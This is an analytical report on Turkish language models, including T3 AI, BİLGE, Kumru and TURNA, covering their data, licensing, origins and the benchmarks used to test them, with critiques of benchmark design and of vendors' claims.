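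Answering strangers in public is a difficult first test for a chatbot. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers users publicly on X, and two days earlier a Turkish court had blocked some of its posts for insulting Erdoğan. The court's decision may have made T3 AI's operators cautious, but there is no evidence that it shortened the beta.

In May 2026, Daily Sabah still gave the July 2025 beta as the project's latest milestone. The model did not return "very soon", and it is unclear whether it has returned since.

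### What did the partners supply?

Anadolu names six partners: the Education Ministry, the broadcaster TRT, the Turkish Academy of Sciences, Anadolu itself, Microsoft and SETA, a pro-government think tank. Turkish Minute adds the Presidency's Digital Transformation Office, and says Microsoft's Turkish office and the Academy gave technical help. Neither outlet specifies what the other partners contributed. The most likely contributions are school materials from the ministry and news archives from TRT and Anadolu, but this is a guess.

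Anadolu is a partner in the project and also the source of much of the news about it, including the descriptions of T3 AI as open-source, ethical and the first Turkish LLM.

Kuyucu told the commission that language models answer only from the sources people feed them, which is the best reason to care about the partner list. He said his team had started work on KÜRE, an encyclopedia where readers can see who wrote and edited each article, to improve those sources. He contrasted it with "free" encyclopedias that in his view are not free, presumably meaning Wikipedia, which Türkiye blocked from 2017 to 2020. Naming the authors makes an encyclopedia more accountable, but it doesn't make it balanced if they all hold similar views.

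There is no direct evidence so far that T3 AI's answers are slanted, but the model was public for less than a day, so outsiders have had little chance to test it. The conjecture is that a model that relies on TRT, Anadolu and SETA will repeat the government's position on subjects where they stay close to it, such as the killing of Armenians in 1915 or Kurdish politics.

How strongly it does so would depend on how the developers use the material. If a news agency supplied ten million stories of 300 words each, they would total 3 billion words, or roughly 6 billion tokens. That is only 2 per cent of a 300-billion-token corpus, and the rest would dilute it. But if the developers fine-tuned the model on those stories, or had it look up answers in them, the same archive could determine nearly everything the model writes about Turkish politics. Anyone with access to the model could check by asking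 it the same contested questions many times in Turkish and English and comparing its answers with those of other models.

Kuyucu also wanted to train on all the Turkish books in the country's libraries, and complained that copyright law prevented it. He argued that the developers needed the books only as strings of Turkish words, so the model could learn how the language works, and not for the information in them. This is hard to reconcile with his argument for KÜRE. Training doesn't separate grammar from content, and a model that learns to predict the next word of a history book also learns the claims in it.

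### Is it open-source?

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, published a version for AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a similar system, all on terms that let anyone use, change and share them.

T3 Foundation's *You Have a Turkish Speaking Family in the Digital World!* calls T3 AI an open source project but offers a volunteer form and an email address instead of a download or a licence. The Foundation did open the model to entrants in a 2024 competition. *T3 AI Hackathon Applications Are Now Open!* promised them the weight files and API access.

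Some T3 AI Hackathon entrants' work is on Hugging Face. One team's repository, *Sebil*, has an MIT licence, which permits almost any use, but no description of its contents. The licence covers only what the team had the right to license, so it doesn't apply to T3 AI itself.

The entrants' files also hint that T3 AI may derive from Meta's Llama. In September 2024 Sahin posted five versions of a model called sebil-t3ai and a hackathon dataset of 71,300 rows. The second version, *sebil-t3ai-v2*, posted under the username sta314, is tagged "llama". Its parameters fill four files of 4.98, 5.00, 4.92 and 1.17 gigabytes, or about 8 billion parameters at two bytes each. Meta's Llama 3 8B has the same number of parameters, stored in four files of nearly the same sizes.

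This doesn't prove that T3 AI was based on Llama. Sahin may have started from Meta's model instead of the Foundation's, and developers can also train a Llama-style model from random parameters. But the hackathon was about T3 AI, the entrant put "t3ai" in the model's name, and training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch would have made little sense in a short competition. The T3 AI of 2024 was more likely than not a further-trained Llama 3. The version in the 2025 beta may have been different.

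Meta's terms for Llama 3 require anyone who distributes a model built on it to pass on Meta's licence and begin the model's name with "Llama 3". If T3 AI is built on Llama 3, the Foundation couldn't simply publish it under that name and a licence of its own choosing.

Kuyucu's position on data is another obstacle. He told the commission that Turkish data should be open-source but that Turkish developers should get to use it first, because otherwise foreign companies would consume it. That is defensible as industrial policy, but open-source licences don't allow a head start for one nationality. So far, the Foundation appears to have kept its open-source promise only in part, and only for hackathon entrants.

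### Is it ethical?

The claim of "ethical AI" has even less support. Anadolu uses the phrase without explaining it, and the Foundation writes of a "fair and compassionate future", which nobody can test. The Foundation's description of the project lacks the details that would make the claim useful: a list of what the model should refuse to write, measurements of how often it gives harmful or biased answers, and rules for personal data in the training text.

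Kuyucu said Turkish institutions urgently needed to develop benchmarks that would show whether a model agrees with the country's cultural values, fits the school curriculum and complies with tax law, and then to label models accordingly. His evidence suggests that some of these tests didn't exist ten weeks before the beta.

A tax benchmark would be fairly easy to build because most tax questions have a correct answer. Cultural values are different because whoever writes the answer key decides what the values are. A model could get full marks on cultural values by repeating the official view and still give dangerous medical advice. Kuyucu also said that a person should remain responsible for decisions made with AI. This is sensible, but it is a rule for users and doesn't limit what the model writes.

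### The competition with TÜBİTAK

The two model builders, TÜBİTAK and the T3 Foundation, also work together. In 2025 they and the Industry Ministry ran TEKNOFEST's *Agentic Turkish Large Language Model Competition*, for models that carry out tasks by using other software.

The developer gives such a model a list of tools. One tool might change a train ticket, given the old date and the new one. When a customer writes *Biletimi cumadan pazara al* ("move my ticket from Friday to Sunday"), the model outputs the tool's name and the two dates, an ordinary program makes the change and returns the result, and the model generates a reply to the customer. The Turkish endings show which date is which, *-dan* for "from" and *-a* for "to", so a model that misreads them will swap the dates. This example is illustrative, because the organisers' public description doesn't set out the actual tasks.

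Students, researchers, entrepreneurs and company staff living in Türkiye could enter in teams of three to six. The first stage was a written report, due on 20 June, and an online exam on 10 July. Teams that advanced on 18 July then developed their applications, with a leaderboard that closed in August and finals in September. TEKNOFEST's *Turkey to Develop Its Own Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) appeared on 27 May, only 24 days before the report was due.

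CodeTrio won the first prize of TL 150,000 (about $3,800 at the time), TrendMiner the second of TL 120,000 and Garuda AI the third of TL 100,000. The three prizes totalled less than 1 per cent of the largest sector grant the ministry offered that summer. The organisers also promised the winners GPU support but did not say how much. For a team that wanted to continue, the support may have been worth more than the cash.

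The agentic competition may have replaced a second T3 AI hackathon. TEKNOFEST's *T3 AI Hackathon* gives the same three prizes for a 2025 fine-tuning contest, but the only winners it lists are from 2024, including Spark for an application and Cogitators for fine-tuning. There is also no sign of a 2026 edition of the agentic competition. In August 2026 TEKNOFEST's website still showed the 2025 calendar and winners, though organisers don't always update their websites.

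### T3 AI and BİLGE side by side

| | T3 AI | BİLGE |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A foundation and a private company | TÜBİTAK, a public body |
| Data | Partners' and volunteers' contributions, not itemised | Books, newspapers, official documents and web text; four related datasets are public |
| Access | One-day beta; weights promised to hackathon entrants | Free download from 11 December 2026 |
| Main purpose | An assistant for the public, and applications built on it | Models for developers to adapt |

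Both projects put Turkish first and seek text from the same state institutions. Neither has made clear whether its main assistant model started from a foreign one, and neither has published safety tests.

The two could complement each other because their purposes differ. TÜBİTAK doesn't want to run a chat service, while the Foundation and Baykar already have a social network that could host one. If BİLGE's licence permits it, the Foundation and Baykar could build the next T3 AI on a TÜBİTAK model and spend their money on the assistant. That would fit Haklıdır's idea of a shared base.

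## Models from Turkish companies and universities, and how they are tested

Developers can train a Turkish language model from scratch or adapt a foreign one. Researchers at Koç University in Istanbul did both and compared the results in *Bridging the Bosphorus* (Acikgoz, Erdogan and Yuret, 2024).

### From scratch or adapted?

The Hamza models, trained from scratch, have between 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They were trained on the Turkish part of CulturaX, a public collection of cleaned web pages. The Turkish part contains 130 billion tokens, and training ran for 300 billion, or a little more than two passes through the text.

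The researchers also adapted Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, and GPT2-xl, a 2019 OpenAI model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They trained both on up to 5 gigabytes of Turkish text, about 2.5 billion tokens. To save money, they used LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of extra ones. By the 6 × N × D formula, training the largest Hamza model took more than 20 times as much computation as adapting Mistral 7B, not counting the computation Mistral used to train the original.

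| Model | Science questions (%) | Common falsehoods (%) | Maths problems (%) | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamza-xl, from scratch | 28.2 | 42.3 | 2.0 | 0.754 |
| GPT2-xl, adapted | 24.7 | 45.0 | 1.7 | 1.152 |
| Mistral 7B, adapted | 39.9 | 46.4 | 5.3 | 0.816 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 32.7 | 41.2 | 17.7 | 1.260 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 43.1 | 44.8 | 30.0 | 0.929 |

The first three columns show scores on English tests that the team translated by machine and then checked by hand. Across the science and falsehood tests, the adapted Mistral averaged 43.12 per cent and Hamza-xl averaged 35.28 per cent. The researchers concluded that adapting a strong foreign model is the best strategy for a language with limited data and hardware.

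That comparison favours Mistral, which has more than five times as many parameters as Hamza-xl. GPT2-xl is a fairer comparison, and Hamza-xl, which was trained from scratch, scored only slightly higher, 35.28 to 34.84. The quality of the starting model seems to matter more than the choice of method.

The last column measures how well a model predicts Turkish news text, and lower is better. Though smaller, Hamza-xl beat the adapted Mistral on it. This gives some support to Haklıdır's complaint that foreign models don't really know Turkish, at least for a foreign model from 2023. Hamza-xl had learned the patterns of Turkish prose but not much about the world. It scored 28 per cent on the science test, barely above guessing among four options.

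Adaptation also lowered Mistral's score on the English science test from 61.5 to 45.9 per cent, and cut its score on maths problems by more than two thirds, even though those problems were in Turkish. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting. It isn't inevitable, since a 7-billion-parameter model adapted by the phone company Turkcell scored 28.4 on the same maths test. But Llama 3 8B, a foreign model released about seven months after the original Mistral, averaged 43.9 on the science and falsehood tests with no Turkish adaptation, slightly above the adapted Mistral.

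Later results are mostly similar. *CETVEL* (Er, Kesen and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 open-weight models on a new Turkish benchmark and found that models tuned for Turkish generally did worse than general ones. Turkish models trained from scratch did worst. The online retailer Trendyol and the software company Commencis had each adapted Mistral 7B, and both adapted models scored below the original. Commencis built its model for banking and finance, so it is a real example of Haklıdır's bank chatbot, built on a French base model. A general benchmark may not measure what matters to a bank.

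Cere-Llama-3-8B, the best of the Turkish group, averaged 28.0, the same as the Llama 3 model it was based on. Its grammar-correction score rose from 34.1 to 46.0, the highest of all, while its translation score fell from 11.3 to 0.1.

MODA, a 2026 model, is a more encouraging case. *Building a Turkish Large Language Model via Continual Pre-Training and Parameter-Efficient Adaptation* describes how MODA's developers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B further on Turkish web text, fine-tuned it, and then merged several specialised versions into one. MODA beat both the base and the instruction version of Qwen2.5-7B on three Turkish tests. Qwen2.5 dates from September 2024, though, so a developer choosing a model today would want to know whether MODA also beats newer Qwen models.

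### TURNA, VBART and Kumru

Researchers at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul published TURNA in January 2024. It has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on about 43 billion tokens of Turkish, including web pages, academic articles and theses, books and parliamentary debates. Anyone can download it, but only for non-commercial research.

The Turkish technology company VNGRS released VBART in March 2024, in versions with 387 million and 740 million parameters. It trained the models on 135 gigabytes of cleaned web text, which it also published. The corpus may have been more useful than the models, because other developers can train on it, while the models' licence forbids commercial use.

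TURNA and VBART are encoder-decoder models, in which one half processes the whole input and the other half generates the output. The design suits tasks like summarising an article or writing a headline, but neither model is a chatbot, and developers have to fine-tune them for each task.

The Turkish company VNGRS introduced its Kumru model in 2025. According to VNGRS's *Kumru-2B*, the company trained the model from scratch on 500 gigabytes of cleaned and deduplicated text for 300 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on a million examples. Each token from a Turkish tokenizer covers roughly five bytes of text, so 500 gigabytes is about 100 billion tokens, and VNGRS probably went through the corpus three times. The only dataset VNGRS names is the public VBART corpus, which makes up about a quarter of the text.

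VNGRS's model comes in two sizes. The smaller one has 2 billion parameters and is open under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. The larger one has 7.4 billion parameters and took 45 days to train, according to *Turkish Language-Specific AI*, an article on Yüzde 100 Yerli, a site that promotes Turkish products. VNGRS offers the larger one to the public only as an online demo, and sells it to companies that want to run it on their own machines.

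VNGRS promotes Kumru partly on price. Yüzde 100 Yerli cites the company's estimate that the hardware to run Kumru costs $2,000, while its closest rival in Turkish would need a $30,000 H100. This estimate overstates the difference, because if the rival is a 27-billion-parameter model, a company can compress it to run on a good gaming card too.

TURNA and Kumru are separate models, but people mix them up. TURNA was made by a university and Kumru by the company VNGRS, and they differ in design, data and licence. *A deep look at the TURNA LLM from Türkiye* (2025), a blog post, has TURNA in its title but describes Kumru-2B and praises the VNGRS team. The models are easy to confuse because both are named after birds (a crane and a dove) and Melikşah Türker worked on both.

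*ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes the other from-scratch model of 2026, which has only 151 million parameters. It was built for a few hundred dollars to prove that the whole process works. It won't compete with the other models in this section, but its maker published the test outputs and result files, which is more than the larger projects usually do.

### What the tests measure

Cetvel, the benchmark from Er and colleagues, covers the widest range of skills. Their 2025 version has 23 tasks, while Yüzde 100 Yerli gives 26 for the one VNGRS used. The tasks fall into seven groups:

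- finding the answer to a question in a passage;
- multiple-choice questions, including proverbs and riddles;
- classifying texts, for example as ironic or offensive;
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another;
- summarising;
- translating;
- correcting grammar.

Some tasks are very Turkish. One checks whether a model can tell *kar* (snow) from *kâr* (profit), where only the circumflex differs.

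In multiple-choice tasks, the software calculates how probable each option is as a continuation of the question and takes the most probable as the answer, so the model doesn't write anything. The 2025 version scores summaries by counting the pairs of neighbouring words they share with a human summary, so a good summary that uses different words scores badly. The final score is the plain average of the seven groups, so grammar correction, which has only one dataset, has as much weight as all the multiple-choice tasks together.

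A single group of tasks can decide the ranking. Llama-3.3-70B ranked first with 34.4, ahead of Aya-Expanse-32B, from the Canadian company Cohere, with 32.5. But Aya scored only 4.5 on grammar correction, while Llama scored 44.1. Without that group, Aya would lead by 37.2 to 32.8.

*Büyük Dil Modelleri için TR-MMLU Benchmark’ı* (Bayram, Fincan and colleagues, 2025) describes TR-MMLU, a benchmark of 6,200 multiple-choice questions in 62 sections, from the driving test to the entrance exam for medical specialists. The model writes its answer, and a second program picks the option closest to it in meaning. The score is the percentage of these picks that are correct. TurkishMMLU is a different benchmark, with about 10,000 high-school questions.

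Scores depend a good deal on how the instructions are worded. In a trial with four versions, Llama 3.1 got between 33 and 47 questions right. The benchmark's questions and answers are also public, so later models may have been trained on them. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) examines another way to make such tests harder, adding more answer options. This makes guessing less likely to succeed, but an option added as a wrong answer can turn out to be defensible.

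TurkBench comes from the Middle East Technical University (METU) and Turkcell. Its 21 subtasks include general knowledge about Turkish life, idioms, exam questions, bias and following instructions. Multiple-choice sections are scored by the percentage of correct answers, and another language model grades the open-ended ones. Some of the maths questions come from TÜBİTAK's own science olympiads, which matters when testing BİLGE because TÜBİTAK could easily have trained it on them. According to METU's *Turkish LLM Benchmark*, the main funder was Turkcell, which also makes Turkish models.

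Some TurkBench scores are hard to believe. Qwen3-32B gets 0.02 on maths, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is about the same size but uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, gets 55.4. The software probably failed to find Qwen3-32B's answers or cut them off before the end. Anyone drawing conclusions from a low BİLGE score should first read some of that model's answers.

### Does Kumru beat models ten times its size?

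VNGRS says that Kumru outperforms Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen-2-72B and Aya-32B overall on Cetvel and excels at grammar correction and summarising. The company does not state the margin in the accompanying text.

The claim may well be true, but it's narrower than it sounds. Scoring 80 on grammar correction instead of Llama's 44.1 would alone add about 5 points to a model's average. The grammar dataset contains artificial errors made with 25 rules, so a company could generate unlimited training examples. There is no evidence that VNGRS did this, but its million fine-tuning examples could include many of this kind.

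The test setup may also help Kumru in a way that has little to do with ability. Cetvel stops every written answer after 64 tokens, and VNGRS reports that other open models need 38 to 98 per cent more tokens than Kumru for the same Turkish text. If VNGRS kept the limit, Kumru could write as much in 64 tokens as its rivals could in 88 to 127, so their summaries and corrected sentences were more likely to be cut off. Kumru's efficient tokenizer, which lowers its running costs, would then also raise its writing scores relative to theirs, even if its writing were no better.

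Cetvel's developers have since switched to scoring summaries by meaning instead of exact words, and Cere-Llama's summarisation score rose from 3.5 to 79.9. The ten leading models all score between 78 and 85 on the new measure, so an advantage on the old one could shrink to almost nothing. There is no Kumru result on the new measure.

VNGRS also compared Kumru with models that were older than it. Qwen2-72B appeared in June 2024, Aya-Expanse in October, Llama 3.3 in December and Gemma 3 in March 2025. Alibaba had replaced Qwen2 twice by the time Kumru came out. Yüzde 100 Yerli names Llama-3-70B, an older model than the Llama 3.3 that VNGRS lists.

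Only the small version, Kumru-2B, has outside test results. Wizwand's *Cross-lingual Question Answering on EXAMS TR* (2026), which collects published scores, lists it at 30.03 per cent on Turkish school exam questions. Kanarya-2B, an earlier model trained from scratch, has the same score, while Llama-3.2-3B has 26.21 per cent and TURNA 23.66. With only 393 questions, differences of 4 points can easily be due to chance, and none of these models scores far above guessing.

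Kumru probably beats those four models on one average, largely because of its scores on two kinds of task. This doesn't show that it knows more than a 70-billion-parameter model or that it would answer an ordinary question better.

### The scores to beat

Foreign models were good at Turkish exams before any of the state-backed models appeared. Bayram and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored 84.8 per cent on TR-MMLU, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 scored 84.4. GPT-4o scored 97 per cent on the driving test and 91 on the medical exam, but 74.5 on the civil-service exam. Llama 3.3, which anyone can download, scored 79.4 overall.

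OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b leads TurkBench's undated leaderboard with 78.6, followed by DeepSeek V3.1 with 75.2. Both came out in August 2025. Gemma 3 27B has 73.0 overall and the highest score on metaphors and idioms, 85.3, which counts against the idea that foreign models can't handle Turkish culture. The leaderboard doesn't include Kumru or TURNA.

The leaderboard also shows that adapting a good base model to Turkish adds little. A Turkish version of Gemma 3 12B scores 71.2, against 71.0 for Google's original. Yıldız Technical University's Turkish-Gemma-9b improves more, scoring 65.3 against 62.7 for Gemma 2 9B. It gained 9 points on idioms and 5 on general knowledge, but dropped from 48.8 to zero on recognising names of people and places, which again looks more like a formatting failure than a lack of knowledge.

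A Hugging Face user called atahanuz has published a test of instruction-following that includes the newest open models. One task is to describe Ramadan traditions in five paragraphs, start the third with a given word, and use *barış* (peace) exactly three times. A program can check these requirements without judging the prose. Qwen3.5-27B averages 79.1 and Qwen3.5-9B 75.8, well ahead of Gemma 3 27B at 65.6. The page is undated, but Qwen3.5 came out in early 2026, so the results are no older than that.

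These are the most useful targets for BİLGE because their sizes match its 27-billion-parameter instruction model and its 9-billion-parameter base model, though the base model would first need to be fine-tuned. A separate test by atahanuz, which covers translation in both directions between Turkish and English, suits BİLGE's translation model. On that test, Gemma 3 27B scores 0.686 out of 1, and TranslateGemma 12B, a specialised Google model less than half the size of BİLGE's translation model, scores 0.695. The 44 points TÜBİTAK published are on a different scale, so someone will have to run BİLGE on this test to compare it with these models.

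### Which was the first Turkish model?

The table lists the models by the date when each became public. Hamza and the adapted Mistral stand for the Koç study.

| Model and maker | First public | Parameters | Starting point | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TURNA, Boğaziçi University | January 2024 | 1.1 billion | From scratch | Download, non-commercial research |
| VBART, VNGRS | March 2024 | 0.39 and 0.74 billion | From scratch | Download, non-commercial |
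| Hamza, Koç University | 2024 | 0.12 to 1.3 billion | From scratch | Download |
| HamzaMistral, Koç University | 2024 | 7 billion | Mistral 7B | Download |
| Commencis LLM, Commencis | 2024 | 7 billion | Mistral 7B | Download |
| T3 AI, T3 Foundation and Baykar | July 2025 | Not stated | Not stated, probably Llama 3 in 2024 | One-day beta; weights promised to hackathon entrants |
| Kumru, VNGRS | 2025 | 2 and 7.4 billion | From scratch | Small version: download, commercial use allowed; large version: demo |
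| MODA | 2026 | 7 billion | Qwen2.5-7B | Research paper |
| BİLGE, TÜBİTAK | June 2026 | 1, 9 and 27 billion | From scratch for 1 and 9 billion; not stated for 27 | Free download from 11 December 2026 |

At least three of these models have been called the first. Anadolu Ajansı described T3 AI that way. Yüzde 100 Yerli called VBART the first large language model for Turkish, and later called Kumru, made by the same company as VBART, Türkiye's first national one.

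Stefan Schweter published BERTurk, a language model trained from scratch on Turkish, in 2020, before any of the three. It fills in missing words but can't write text, so it doesn't count as an LLM in the sense used here.

TURNA has a better claim than any of the three to be the first Turkish model that generates text, has at least a billion parameters and was trained from scratch. Its paper appeared about five weeks before VBART's. In the VBART paper, VNGRS made the narrower claim that VBART was the first Turkish *sequence-to-sequence* (encoder-decoder) LLM trained from scratch, but TURNA has that design too. T3 AI was announced first, in December 2023, but the public couldn't use it for another nineteen months, and it probably wasn't trained from scratch. Kumru, with 7.4 billion parameters, was much larger than the earlier models trained from scratch. BİLGE's 9-billion-parameter base model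 will be the largest trained from scratch if TÜBİTAK's description of it is right.

Haklıdır told parliament in February 2025 that only TÜBİTAK was developing a base model in Türkiye. As a general statement this was wrong, because TURNA, VBART and Hamza were already public, and Acikgoz and colleagues had run their experiments partly on computers belonging to ULAKBİM, TÜBİTAK's computing centre. He may have been right at the time if he meant a model with many billions of parameters, since Kumru appeared only later that year.
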